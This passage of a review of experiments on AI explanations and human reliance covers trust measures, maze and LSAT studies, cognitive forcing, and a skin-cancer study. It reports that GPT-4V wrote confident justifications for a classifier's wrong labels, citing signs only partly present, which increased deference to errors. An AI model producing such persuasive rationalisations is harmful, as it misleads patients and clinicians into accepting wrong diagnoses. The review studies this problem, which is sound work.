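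The measure also covers only harmful reliance; reliance on good advice was counted separately. When participants were wrong at first and the best classifier was right, they switched to its label 32% of the time with faithful highlights and 26% without highlights. Taken at face value, the highlights raised acceptance of right advice by 6 percentage points and of wrong advice by 30.

A larger experiment found the same mismatch, which makes small samples a less likely explanation. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *It's Complicated*, tested three types of explanation on three classifiers with 959 participants. The effect of explanations on trust again depended on the classifier's accuracy, and participants' stated trust again differed from their behaviour. A researcher who used only one of the two measures could therefore have reached a different conclusion.

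### How people judge accuracy

Users outside a laboratory rarely know a model's true accuracy, but they may have a figure from the manufacturer, and they have their own experience of the system. In 2019, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested the effect of each on trust in large randomised experiments with lay people, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They varied the model's stated accuracy on test data and the accuracy participants then saw in use. They measured trust by questionnaire and by how often people revised a prediction to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change with what people saw for themselves.

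In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) also showed participants the model's confidence in its predictions. This changed what participants believed about the model's accuracy. But stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed the model and how much they said they trusted it, especially once they had seen it perform. Doctors often have much less chance to see how a model performs than participants in an experiment do. A radiologist may wait weeks for the biopsy that shows whether she or the AI was right, and many patients never have a biopsy.

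Explanations can distort people's judgement of a system's accuracy, even when those people have watched it work. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed participants 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier. The classifier was right on either 95% or 70% of them. One group saw no explanations. A second saw boxes around features a person would use, such as ears and snouts, and a third saw boxes around trees in the background or vague patches of fur. Participants then predicted whether the classifier would be right on 50 new photographs.

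Participants who saw the meaningless boxes significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, although its labels were right just as often for them as for the other groups. Their suspicion was still reasonable, because a real model that recognises dogs by the trees behind them may fail on a dog photographed indoors, just as a model that reads a hospital's tag may fail at another hospital. The experiment can't show whether this suspicion would have helped people, because the researchers drew the boxes by hand and there was no model behind them.

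The wording of an accuracy figure can also affect trust. In 2025 Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose a system as if they were buying one for an organisation. The more accurate systems were harder to understand. Some participants read the systems' accuracy rates (for example, "right in 95% of cases") and others read the equivalent error rates ("wrong in 5% of cases"). The wording changed how trustworthy people found the systems but not which system they chose. Telling participants that they would have to justify their choice did not change it either.

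Participants favoured performance over transparency more strongly in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. This fits the tweet experiment, in which accuracy mattered more than explanation, but it is evidence of what people want rather than of what helps them decide. The study also presented the trade-off between performance and transparency as a given. If Rudin is right that readable models lose little accuracy on tables of meaningful data, some buyers of medical software will give up transparency for very little extra accuracy.

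### Trust when the output is wrong

Users who trust a good system still have to notice its mistakes. One theory, called expectation violation, is that they expect a sound answer and look harder when the AI's output doesn't fit what they can see for themselves. An explanation should help by pointing them to the evidence the AI relied on. If a program gives a job applicant a low score because of "little work experience" and the applicant's CV lists ten years of it, the mistake should be obvious.

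Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this theory in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026). They gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants and an algorithm's rating of each applicant's suitability. Three ratings were accurate, and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw explanations. The researchers measured trusting behaviour by how close a participant's own rating stayed to the algorithm's. For example, if the algorithm gives an applicant 45 points, a participant who settles on 50 shows more trust than one who settles on 70.

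People noticed the bad ratings. They reported less trust in the system after seeing them and moved further away from them. Explanations made little difference when the rating was accurate, but when it was too low, they kept participants closer to it. The researchers had predicted that explanations would make the errors stand out, but the explanations seem to have made wrong ratings more convincing.

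The evidence that violated expectations caused the loss of trust is weaker. Hunsicker and colleagues controlled which ratings were wrong, but they only measured how far each participant's expectations had been violated, so something else could have caused both the violation and the distrust. They also disclose that they had registered a different plan before they put expectation violation at the centre of their model. The effect of explanations on behaviour doesn't depend on this part of the theory, but it was tested with only one kind of error. Every wrong rating was too low, and people might respond differently to a program that rates a weak applicant too highly.

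In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), users' confidence in the model's wrong predictions tended to rise as the model gave more explanation. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, which covers explanations of hate-speech classifications, people trusted explanations written by GPT language models more than those from an older model. But their trust was almost as high when the classification was wrong as when it was right (96% to 98% of the level), and they could not reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

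Some users may not read explanations closely enough to catch a mistake. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) studied trust in decision-support systems and unexpectedly found that many participants spent little time on the explanations. An explanation can reassure someone who only glances at it, because its presence suggests that the system has reasons. Users have to compare the explanation with the evidence to find a contradiction between them.

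Results were better in mushroom hunting, where people used an AI to help judge whether a mushroom was safe to eat. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, which draws on three studies, reports that visual explanations can lead to more adequate trust and more correct decisions. This may be because a mushroom picker can compare a highlighted feature with the mushroom in front of her. A recruiter who reads that an applicant scored low on "experience" still has to decide how much experience is enough, and the explanation may influence that judgement too.

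### Why more trust is the wrong target

Suppose a pneumonia model is right on 60% of X-rays, but the doctors who use it believe it is right on 80%. The hospital adds heat maps, which repeatedly highlight the tag in the corner of the film, and the doctors lower their estimate to 65%. Their estimate is now off by 5 percentage points instead of 20, which is the kind of improvement a good explanation should produce, even though the heat maps would look like a failure on a trust questionnaire. If the model had been right on 95% of X-rays, the same loss of trust would have made the doctors' estimate less accurate.

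A change in average trust therefore can't show whether an explanation worked unless the researcher also knows how good the model is. Researchers nevertheless often test for an increase. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, finds that the literature does not currently prioritise appropriate trust and recommends studying whether explanations help users tell reliable outputs from unreliable ones. In Lee and See's terms, this means measuring resolution as well as calibration. A simple version is

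resolution = average trust in right outputs − average trust in wrong outputs.

In the hate-speech study, people trusted wrong classifications almost as much as right ones. If they had given the right ones an average trust score of 4.0 out of 5, they would have given the wrong ones between 3.84 and 3.92. Raising or lowering both scores together would change how much people trust the system but wouldn't help them catch errors.

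Making people more suspicious doesn't solve this either. Highlighting random words made participants less willing to follow the mediocre tweet classifier, whether it was right or wrong. Participants who had first made the same mistake as the classifier corrected themselves 19% of the time with random highlights, compared with 5% with none. But participants who had first been wrong when the classifier was right accepted its correction only 19% of the time with random highlights, down from 33% with none.

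### What each measure captures

Raees and Papangelis distinguish perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which researchers infer from behaviour. Perceived trust can be wrong because users may misjudge how good a system is.

Questionnaire scores can also reflect a general good impression of the software. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used the same questionnaire as the tweet experiment, for a task in which software suggests which settings to try next. Unlike in the tweet experiment, explanations raised the total trust score, whether they were rules, pictures or text. They also raised the score for "propensity to trust", which is supposed to measure how much a person trusts automated systems in general. A few explanations probably didn't change that general tendency, so some of the increase in the other scores may also reflect a pleasant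 experience with the software.

Behavioural measures avoid this problem, but the simplest ones don't distinguish good reliance from bad. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer. In an invented example, two radiographers each read the same 100 films with an AI that is right on 80. Each radiographer is right on 70 when working alone, and initially disagrees with the AI on 30. The AI is right on 20 of those 30.

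| | First radiographer | Second radiographer |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Switching rate | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 88% |
| Final accuracy | 88% | 68% |

The two radiographers have the same agreement and switching rates, and they might well give the same answers on a questionnaire. But the AI raised the first radiographer's accuracy by 18 percentage points and lowered the second's by two. A study that reported only agreement or switching would show no difference between them.

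For this reason Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured reliance only by accuracy, agreement or switching. After applying this and their other criteria, they kept 22 papers from 729 search results. Twenty of these also used subjective measures such as questionnaires, which can help show why people relied on the AI as they did. The studies tried various ways of improving reliance, including explanations. Raees and Papangelis count seven with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and only two tested people with experience of the field or of AI.

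## Laboratory experiments with lay people: do explanations improve decisions?

Most experiments on reliance on AI test members of the public, who are far easier to recruit than doctors. Researchers can enroll hundreds of participants and change one feature of an explanation at a time, which helps them find out why explanations fail as well as how often.

By 2020 many papers had reported that people decide better when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in nearly all of these papers, the AI would have done better without the person. In one study, people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People can make gains like that simply by copying the AI.

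### When people and AI are equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, compared with 85% to 87% and 67% for people in pilot tests. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, which left about 100 in each condition after screening. For the reviews, they paid an extra bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach just by copying the AI.

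Some participants had no AI, some saw its answer with a confidence figure, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that LIME scored as most influential. No automatic method gave usable explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers adapted short arguments from a test-preparation book. One version explained only the AI's answer, another explained its top two, and an "adaptive" version added the second explanation only when the AI was unsure.

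On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Both assisted groups did better than either people alone or the AI alone, which scored 84%, but adding the explanation did not measurably improve accuracy. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either, and highlights chosen by a person did no better than those from LIME.

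On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw the AI's answer explained did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. On the book reviews, however, people shown explanations did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people shown only its confidence. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and participants found out after every review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to distrust the AI. One participant reported no longer taking its advice after getting two answers wrong.

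The adaptive version partly worked. When the AI was unsure, people who saw arguments for both answers agreed with it less often. Their accuracy didn't improve, because people who doubt the AI still have to find the right answer, and because the AI was confident in some of its wrong answers. In a coded sample of participants' accounts, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlights to read faster.

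### When people can see the whole model

LIME's highlights are only an approximation, so unfaithful explanations might have caused some of this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ruled that out in their own experiments by using a model simple enough to show in full on the screen. It estimated the prices of New York apartments by adding $350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot and a constant. Some of the 1,250 participants in the first experiment saw these numbers, while others saw only the resulting price. The researchers also tested an eight-feature version that gave the same rounded prices for almost every apartment in the test. A fifth group had no model. The groups with a model differed only in how it was presented, so any differences in their decisions had to come from the presentation.

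Participants who could see the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. On ordinary apartments, they didn't follow it more closely than other participants did, even though their adjustments made the estimates worse on average.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to the model's estimate. People who saw the model's inner workings stayed closer to this inflated price than people who saw only the output, even though the bathroom figure should have alerted them to the error. For the other apartment, which was real and had two bathrooms, people with no model guessed the price more accurately than people with a model. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people, and got similar results.

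These experiments are also evidence against a common way of testing explanations, which is to ask users to predict an AI's output. Researchers who use this test assume that someone who can make these predictions understands the AI and will use it well. People in the apartment experiment who saw the clear two-feature model could predict its output, but this didn't help them catch its errors.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested whether asking people to predict an AI's answer is a good substitute for having them make decisions with its help. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI, right 75% of the time, that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The other showed four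 meals that the AI had classed as similar and left users to draw their own conclusion. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and then predicted the AI's answer. In another, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's help.

People who predicted what the AI would decide preferred and trusted the similar meals more. People who made the decisions themselves preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals. So a developer who relied on the prediction test would have misjudged what users wanted, and one who followed users' preferences would have picked the explanation that was worse for catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues think the prediction test is misleading because it forces people to study the explanation, which they may not bother to do when making a decision.

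### Reasons as a sign of competence

These failures may occur because people take the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the AI is competent. This would explain why people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment accepted both right and wrong advice more often, and why highlights chosen by a person were no more useful than LIME's. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which explanations with no useful content could raise trust.

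The same 2026 paper reports an experiment on a related kind of transparency, in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The model had assessed each car from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and the rest also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. People treated agreement as a clue to whether the advice was right, even though it was not.

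| | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Separate verdicts agree: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Separate verdicts differ: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Separate verdicts differ: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The researchers expected the display to help most when the verdicts conflicted, but people hardly reacted to a conflict. One possible reason is that they treated agreement as independent confirmation, even though both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. A hospital program that reports separately on a patient's scan and blood tests could create the same impression.

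Participants were reasonable to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, since the two probably do go together in many real systems. Nobody told them which cars they had got wrong, so they had no chance to learn that this wasn't true in the experiment.

Two experiments also provide evidence against this account. If people took any explanation as a sign of competence, useless explanations should increase overreliance, but they didn't. Random highlights made people less willing to follow the mediocre tweet filter. In a maze experiment, people overrelied about as much with tedious written explanations as with none. The maze paper proposes a different theory.

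### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many will just accept the answer. They describe the choice in words, but a rough inequality captures it. Checking pays if

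(1 − A) · d · V > c,

where A is the AI's accuracy, d is the chance that a check leads the user to correct an error, V is the value of being right instead of wrong, and c is the cost of the effort. Suppose the AI is wrong on one case in five, checking always exposes the error, and a right answer earns 50 cents. A check is then worth 10 cents on average. If a right answer earns one cent, a check is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would bother.

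To test the theory, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people across five studies find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people scored without it in pilots. Its explanation was a line drawn along the route. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

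On small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the line made no difference to overreliance, as the researchers had predicted, because the maze was easy to solve without it. On large mazes (50 by 50 squares), the line reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The researchers had also expected a reduction in overreliance on medium mazes but didn't find one.

The researchers then made the explanation harder to check by replacing the line with written directions ("left, left, up, right"). People followed wrong advice more often with the directions than with the line, and about as often as people with no explanation. When they made the check trivial by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

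In a study of 114 people, participants also followed wrong advice less often when a correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one. In the last study, participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the explanation for less. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find how much a participant would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for the line on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions.

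This is good evidence that overreliance isn't a fixed flaw in human thinking, but weaker evidence that explanations will reduce it elsewhere. The maze explanations were designed so that a wrong answer always came with a visible flaw in the explanation. By contrast, when LIME highlights three positive phrases in a beer review, the highlights can look the same whether the review is really positive or ends in a complaint the AI missed.

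The inequality also implies a problem for hospitals, because users gain less from checking any one answer as the AI gets more accurate, unless a mistake would have very serious consequences. If the AI is wrong only once in a hundred cases, even the 50-cent check is worth half a cent on average.

### Can the user verify the answer?

Fok and Weld go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer, and that for many tasks no explanation could do this. Their model is a class of computer science problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, finding a way to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbours match may take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border.

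The same kind of explanation can pass or fail this test depending on the task. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reader learns why the AI chose that label but has to read the whole review to find out that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

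If users can tell perfectly whether the AI is right, and solve the problem themselves when it isn't, then

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) · h,

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy alone. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that picks the right label for a picture only 10% of the time. With it, a person who scores 80% alone would reach 82%, and one who scores 50% would reach 55%. Even a very poor AI can't hurt people who can check its answers cheaply. In terms of the earlier formula, p has risen to 1 and q has stayed at the person's own skill.

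On this view, faithfulness, which most technical tests are meant to measure, matters little for a single decision. A justification the AI made up afterwards is fine if it helps the user confirm the answer, while a printout of every weight in a large model would be faithful but useless. A faithful explanation may expose a gross fault, for example by highlighting something outside the lung in a scan for lung cancer. But the diagnosis may still be right for the wrong reason, so the doctor has to work it out from scratch.

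Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of these results, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

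That split is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the explanations, and it is hard to keep such knowledge from influencing borderline cases. They classified the written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task as not allowing verification. Yet when Cohen and colleagues used similar questions in 2026, arguments written by a language model helped people both follow right answers and correct wrong ones. Perhaps a clearer argument is easier to check against the question. If so, whether people can verify an answer depends on the quality of the explanation as well as on the task. Fok and Weld allow for this by describing verifiability as a spectrum.

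The cost theory and the verification theory mostly agree, but they imply different remedies for hard cases. Higher stakes or a better display should help if effort is the main obstacle, but not if the answer can't be verified at all. For example, nobody can confirm today that a patient will return to hospital within a month, however long they look at the explanation.

Researchers usually score reliance by outcome, which can lead them to grade the same decision differently. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice would be graded appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to judge whether the user relied on whoever was more likely to be right, the user or the AI, given what anyone could have known at the time.

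### Too much to look at

None of this fully explains why people who saw the apartment model's numbers did worse than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. Seeing so many numbers may have drawn people's attention to the model and away from the oddity of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

Anchoring is another possible cause. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's output before giving their own price, and their guess stayed on the screen. Those who could see the model guessed its inflated price well, and may then have kept their own price close to it.

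In a fourth experiment, the researchers removed the guessing step and divided 800 new participants into four groups. Two groups saw the model's inner workings and two didn't. In each pair, one group also got a warning in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the workings again stayed closer to the absurd prices, so anchoring on their own guess can't fully explain the effect. With the warning, people corrected the model more overall, and the researchers no longer found a significant difference between those who saw the workings and those who didn't.

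The warning told people about the apartment and nothing about the model, yet it was more useful than seeing exactly how the model worked. A hospital system could similarly flag a patient who is unlike those in its training data. But the researchers knew which apartments were strange and wrote the warnings themselves. Real software would have to detect the strange cases, and would sometimes miss them or raise false alarms.

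The overload theory also fits the results for the eight-feature version. In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight of its numbers were the worst at predicting its output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the fact.

### Making people think first

An interface can make it harder for people to accept a program's advice without checking it, an approach designers call cognitive forcing. The program might make users wait before it shows its advice, or ask for their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation next to the recommendation.

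Vasconcelos and colleagues, discussing the experiment, note that forcing also made people less likely to follow correct advice, and that participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose software based on staff preferences could easily reject the safer design.

The benefit also went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", a personality measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thinking. Other research has found that these people also gain most from useful but tiring software features in general. Forcing may therefore do least for the users most inclined to accept an answer without thinking. In the maze studies, by contrast, the researchers didn't find the interaction they had predicted between this trait and the benefit of an explanation on hard mazes. They suggest that those mazes were so hard that even people who enjoy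 thinking gave up on checking.

The apartment experiments hint that asking people for their own answer first helps. In the third experiment, people priced all twelve apartments before they knew they would get help from a model, and seeing the model's workings no longer did harm. But this experiment also differed from the others in other ways, so the early pricing may not be why the harm disappeared.

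Bansal and colleagues point out that a doctor who has to reach her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can't save time by using it. As a compromise, they suggest that the AI explain its diagnosis only when it differs from hers.

### Evidence for each option

A more radical remedy is to drop the recommendation. Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", in which the program presents evidence for and against each possible answer and the person chooses. For a patient's scan, it might list which findings fit pneumonia, which fit heart failure, and which count against each, instead of displaying "pneumonia, 80%". Fok and Weld class this as a form of cognitive forcing, and expect it to reduce the influence of a single suggested answer but require more mental effort.

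Fok and Weld's maze examples suggest when an explanation might help. The user has to decide which of three exits has the shortest route from the start. An AI that picks one exit and draws the path to it barely helps, since the user still has to find the other two paths. If it draws the shortest path to all three, the user can compare them at a glance. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would outperform the AI with the second display but not the first.

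Bansal and colleagues came close to testing Miller's idea when they explained the AI's top two answers. People seemed less inclined to follow the AI's wrong answers than when they saw an explanation for only one, but they were no more accurate overall, and fewer of them rated this kind of explanation as useful. However, participants still saw which answer the AI favoured, and Miller's central proposal is to remove that information. On the LSAT questions, the researchers also had to write a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. This is a difficulty for any version of Miller's proposal, because a persuasive argument for a wrong answer can mislead people even when the AI doesn't recommend that answer.

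### Matching the support to the task

Cohen and colleagues' experiments suggest that no format is best everywhere. Their LSAT experiment tested the AI's answer alone, probabilities, a language model's explanations, and the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

| Support on LSAT questions | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
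| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

They also gave 100 people visual puzzles that involve choosing the panel that completes a pattern. People scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI. Scores did not differ significantly between people who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw an explanation, a heat map or its probabilities. People corrected errors least often with the language model's explanations (16.2%) and most often with probabilities (37.5%), the reverse of the pattern on the LSAT. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

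The reversal may have occurred because readers can easily compare an argument in words with a question in words, but have to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture before checking it. The AI also often spread its probabilities over several answers on the puzzles, a useful sign of doubt, while on the LSAT it was often almost certain of wrong answers. But the two experiments used different models too, so Cohen and colleagues can't say which difference mattered.

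On the puzzles, accuracy would have been 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the second, and used the person's answer otherwise. That is higher than any group of people achieved by deciding for themselves when to trust the AI. The researchers calculated the figure from answers people had already given, without testing such a program, so it is only a benchmark. Still, it suggests that an AI's probabilities can contain useful information that people don't fully use.

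### What these experiments leave open about professionals

A typical participant in Bansal and colleagues' review experiments spent 13 minutes on the task and earned $3.35. Participants in most of the maze studies got $4 whether they were right or wrong. Cohen and colleagues tested science and engineering students, and the used-car experiment excluded professional dealers. It is unclear in which direction the results would change with doctors.

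Doctors know more than lay people, which should make explanations more useful to them. Someone who doesn't know what a tumour looks like can't use a heat map to check a diagnosis, but a radiologist may see at once from the marked spot whether the AI is right. She will also be more confident in her own view. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, people who were least confident in their first answer switched to the AI's conflicting answer 82% of the time, while the most confident switched 36% of the time. An expert's confidence could protect her from bad advice or cause her to ignore good advice, depending on how well founded that confidence is.

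A doctor also faces higher stakes. The maze results suggest that higher stakes should encourage checking, but Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over, because people treat the threat of a serious loss differently from a small bonus. A doctor on a busy ward also has less time to spare for checking than someone solving mazes at home. Experts still use mental shortcuts, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people favour them even in medical diagnosis.

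A short session can't show how reliance develops over months of use. Participants in the review experiments found out after every item whether they had been right, so they could adjust to the AI quickly. Clinicians seldom get that feedback. The laboratory AIs were also wrong on 16% to 40% of the test items, partly because researchers need enough errors to measure how people respond to them. A doctor whose program is wrong once in several hundred cases would rarely find an error by checking it, and might have stopped checking by the time one occurred.

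## Experiments on reading medical images with AI explanations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether medical training changes how people respond to AI explanations. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, they gave 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians the same four kinds of AI support for diagnosing skin disease. They also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

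### Four kinds of support

Each lay participant looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (a harmless mole). The photographs were split evenly between melanomas and nevi, and also between dark and lighter skin. Beforehand, participants studied a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours. The researchers trained the AI classifier themselves and chose the photographs so that it was right on exactly 10 of the 12.

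The physicians had a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in as many as three possible diagnoses for each, starting with the most likely. The classifier for this task covered 34 conditions and was right on about 79% of the images.

All participants saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. One group, the AI-only condition, saw nothing else. A second group also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, and a third also saw three similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth group also read a short text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that could process images.

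The classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote the explanation. The researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's label, and instructed it to list the reasons for that label in short bullet points, naming only signs it was certain of. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier worked, so its text justified the label rather than describing how the classifier reached it. It gave reasons for wrong labels as well as right ones.

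The researchers also varied when people saw the AI's suggestion. In the human-first version, people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and answered again. In the AI-first version, they saw the suggestion with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden.

### Lay people: larger gains and larger losses

The AI raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone was right 83.3% of the time. Almost all of the improvement came from benign moles (nevi), where accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. On melanomas it rose by half a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. For someone checking a mole at home, this would mean fewer false alarms but no better chance of spotting a cancer.

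The gain in accuracy depended on the kind of support and on whether the AI was right. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the unaided to the aided answer.

| Support | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

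The text helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published article by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, rounds the same two figures for the text to 13% and 21%.

The differences between the text and the bare diagnosis are less certain than they look in the table. The text's advantage across all images was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and neither was its advantage when the AI was right (p = 0.18) or its disadvantage when the AI was wrong (p = 0.11). But people's accuracy depended significantly more on whether the AI was right when they saw the text (p = 0.03). This is evidence that the text increased deference to the AI, but not that it improved or worsened decisions overall.

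The team-accuracy formula shows how the two effects combine. If A is the AI's accuracy, then

change in accuracy = A × (change when the AI is right) + (1 − A) × (change when the AI is wrong).

This gives 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points, for the text and about 4.7 for the bare diagnosis. Both match the reported averages apart from rounding. Over 1,000 images, people with the text would get about 40 more right than people with the bare diagnosis among the images the AI got right, and about 11 fewer among those it got wrong.

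Xu and colleagues do not calculate what would happen with a worse AI, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If people responded in the same way, the text would stop beating the bare diagnosis once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%:

A × (13.4 − 8.6) = (1 − A) × (21.1 − 14.6), so A = 6.5 / 11.3 ≈ 0.58.

But by then, both kinds of support would already be doing harm. By the same arithmetic, people would do better without any AI once its accuracy fell below about 63% if it gave only a diagnosis, or 61% if it also gave the text. So whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth using, people do better on average with the text than with the bare diagnosis. The case against giving lay people the text has to be that they stop catching some of the AI's errors, which could involve cancers.

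People would probably respond somewhat differently to a much worse AI, since Yin and colleagues found that people adjust their trust to the accuracy they observe. But a patient who checks one mole has little chance to observe how accurate the AI is.

### Why the text persuaded people

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, poor text raised lay people's accuracy more than poor heat maps or poorly matched photographs did. This means that readers accepted the advice even when the reasons for it were weak. When the AI was wrong, the text also weakened the link between how confident people were and how often they were right.

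GPT-4V rarely invented warning signs. More often it cited a real one that was only partly present or hard to see. In one case the classifier labelled a harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the label by pointing out that the two halves of the mole did not match. The observation was correct, but a reader who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign had no way of knowing that some harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

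Xu and colleagues suggest that text is easier to accept than other explanations because it gives a complete account. Readers have to interpret a heat map and carefully compare similar photographs, but a sentence about an irregular border connects what they see to a conclusion. It may also change what they see, by drawing their attention to a border they would otherwise have thought was normal.

The instructions to GPT-4V may have made this worse. The researchers asked it for brief reasons and certain signs, which they acknowledge could produce a confident tone, and did not ask for evidence against the diagnosis. A text that listed the signs for and against the diagnosis might have had a different effect, and so might one from a newer model, since GPT-4V is now old.

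### Physicians: resistance or lack of room to fall?

Without AI, physicians put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time and included it among their three diagnoses 16.1% of the time. With AI these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 points. The increases in first-choice accuracy were:

- diagnosis and confidence only: 25.8 points
- with heat map: 21.6 points
- with similar photographs: 21.0 points
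- with written text: 17.7 points

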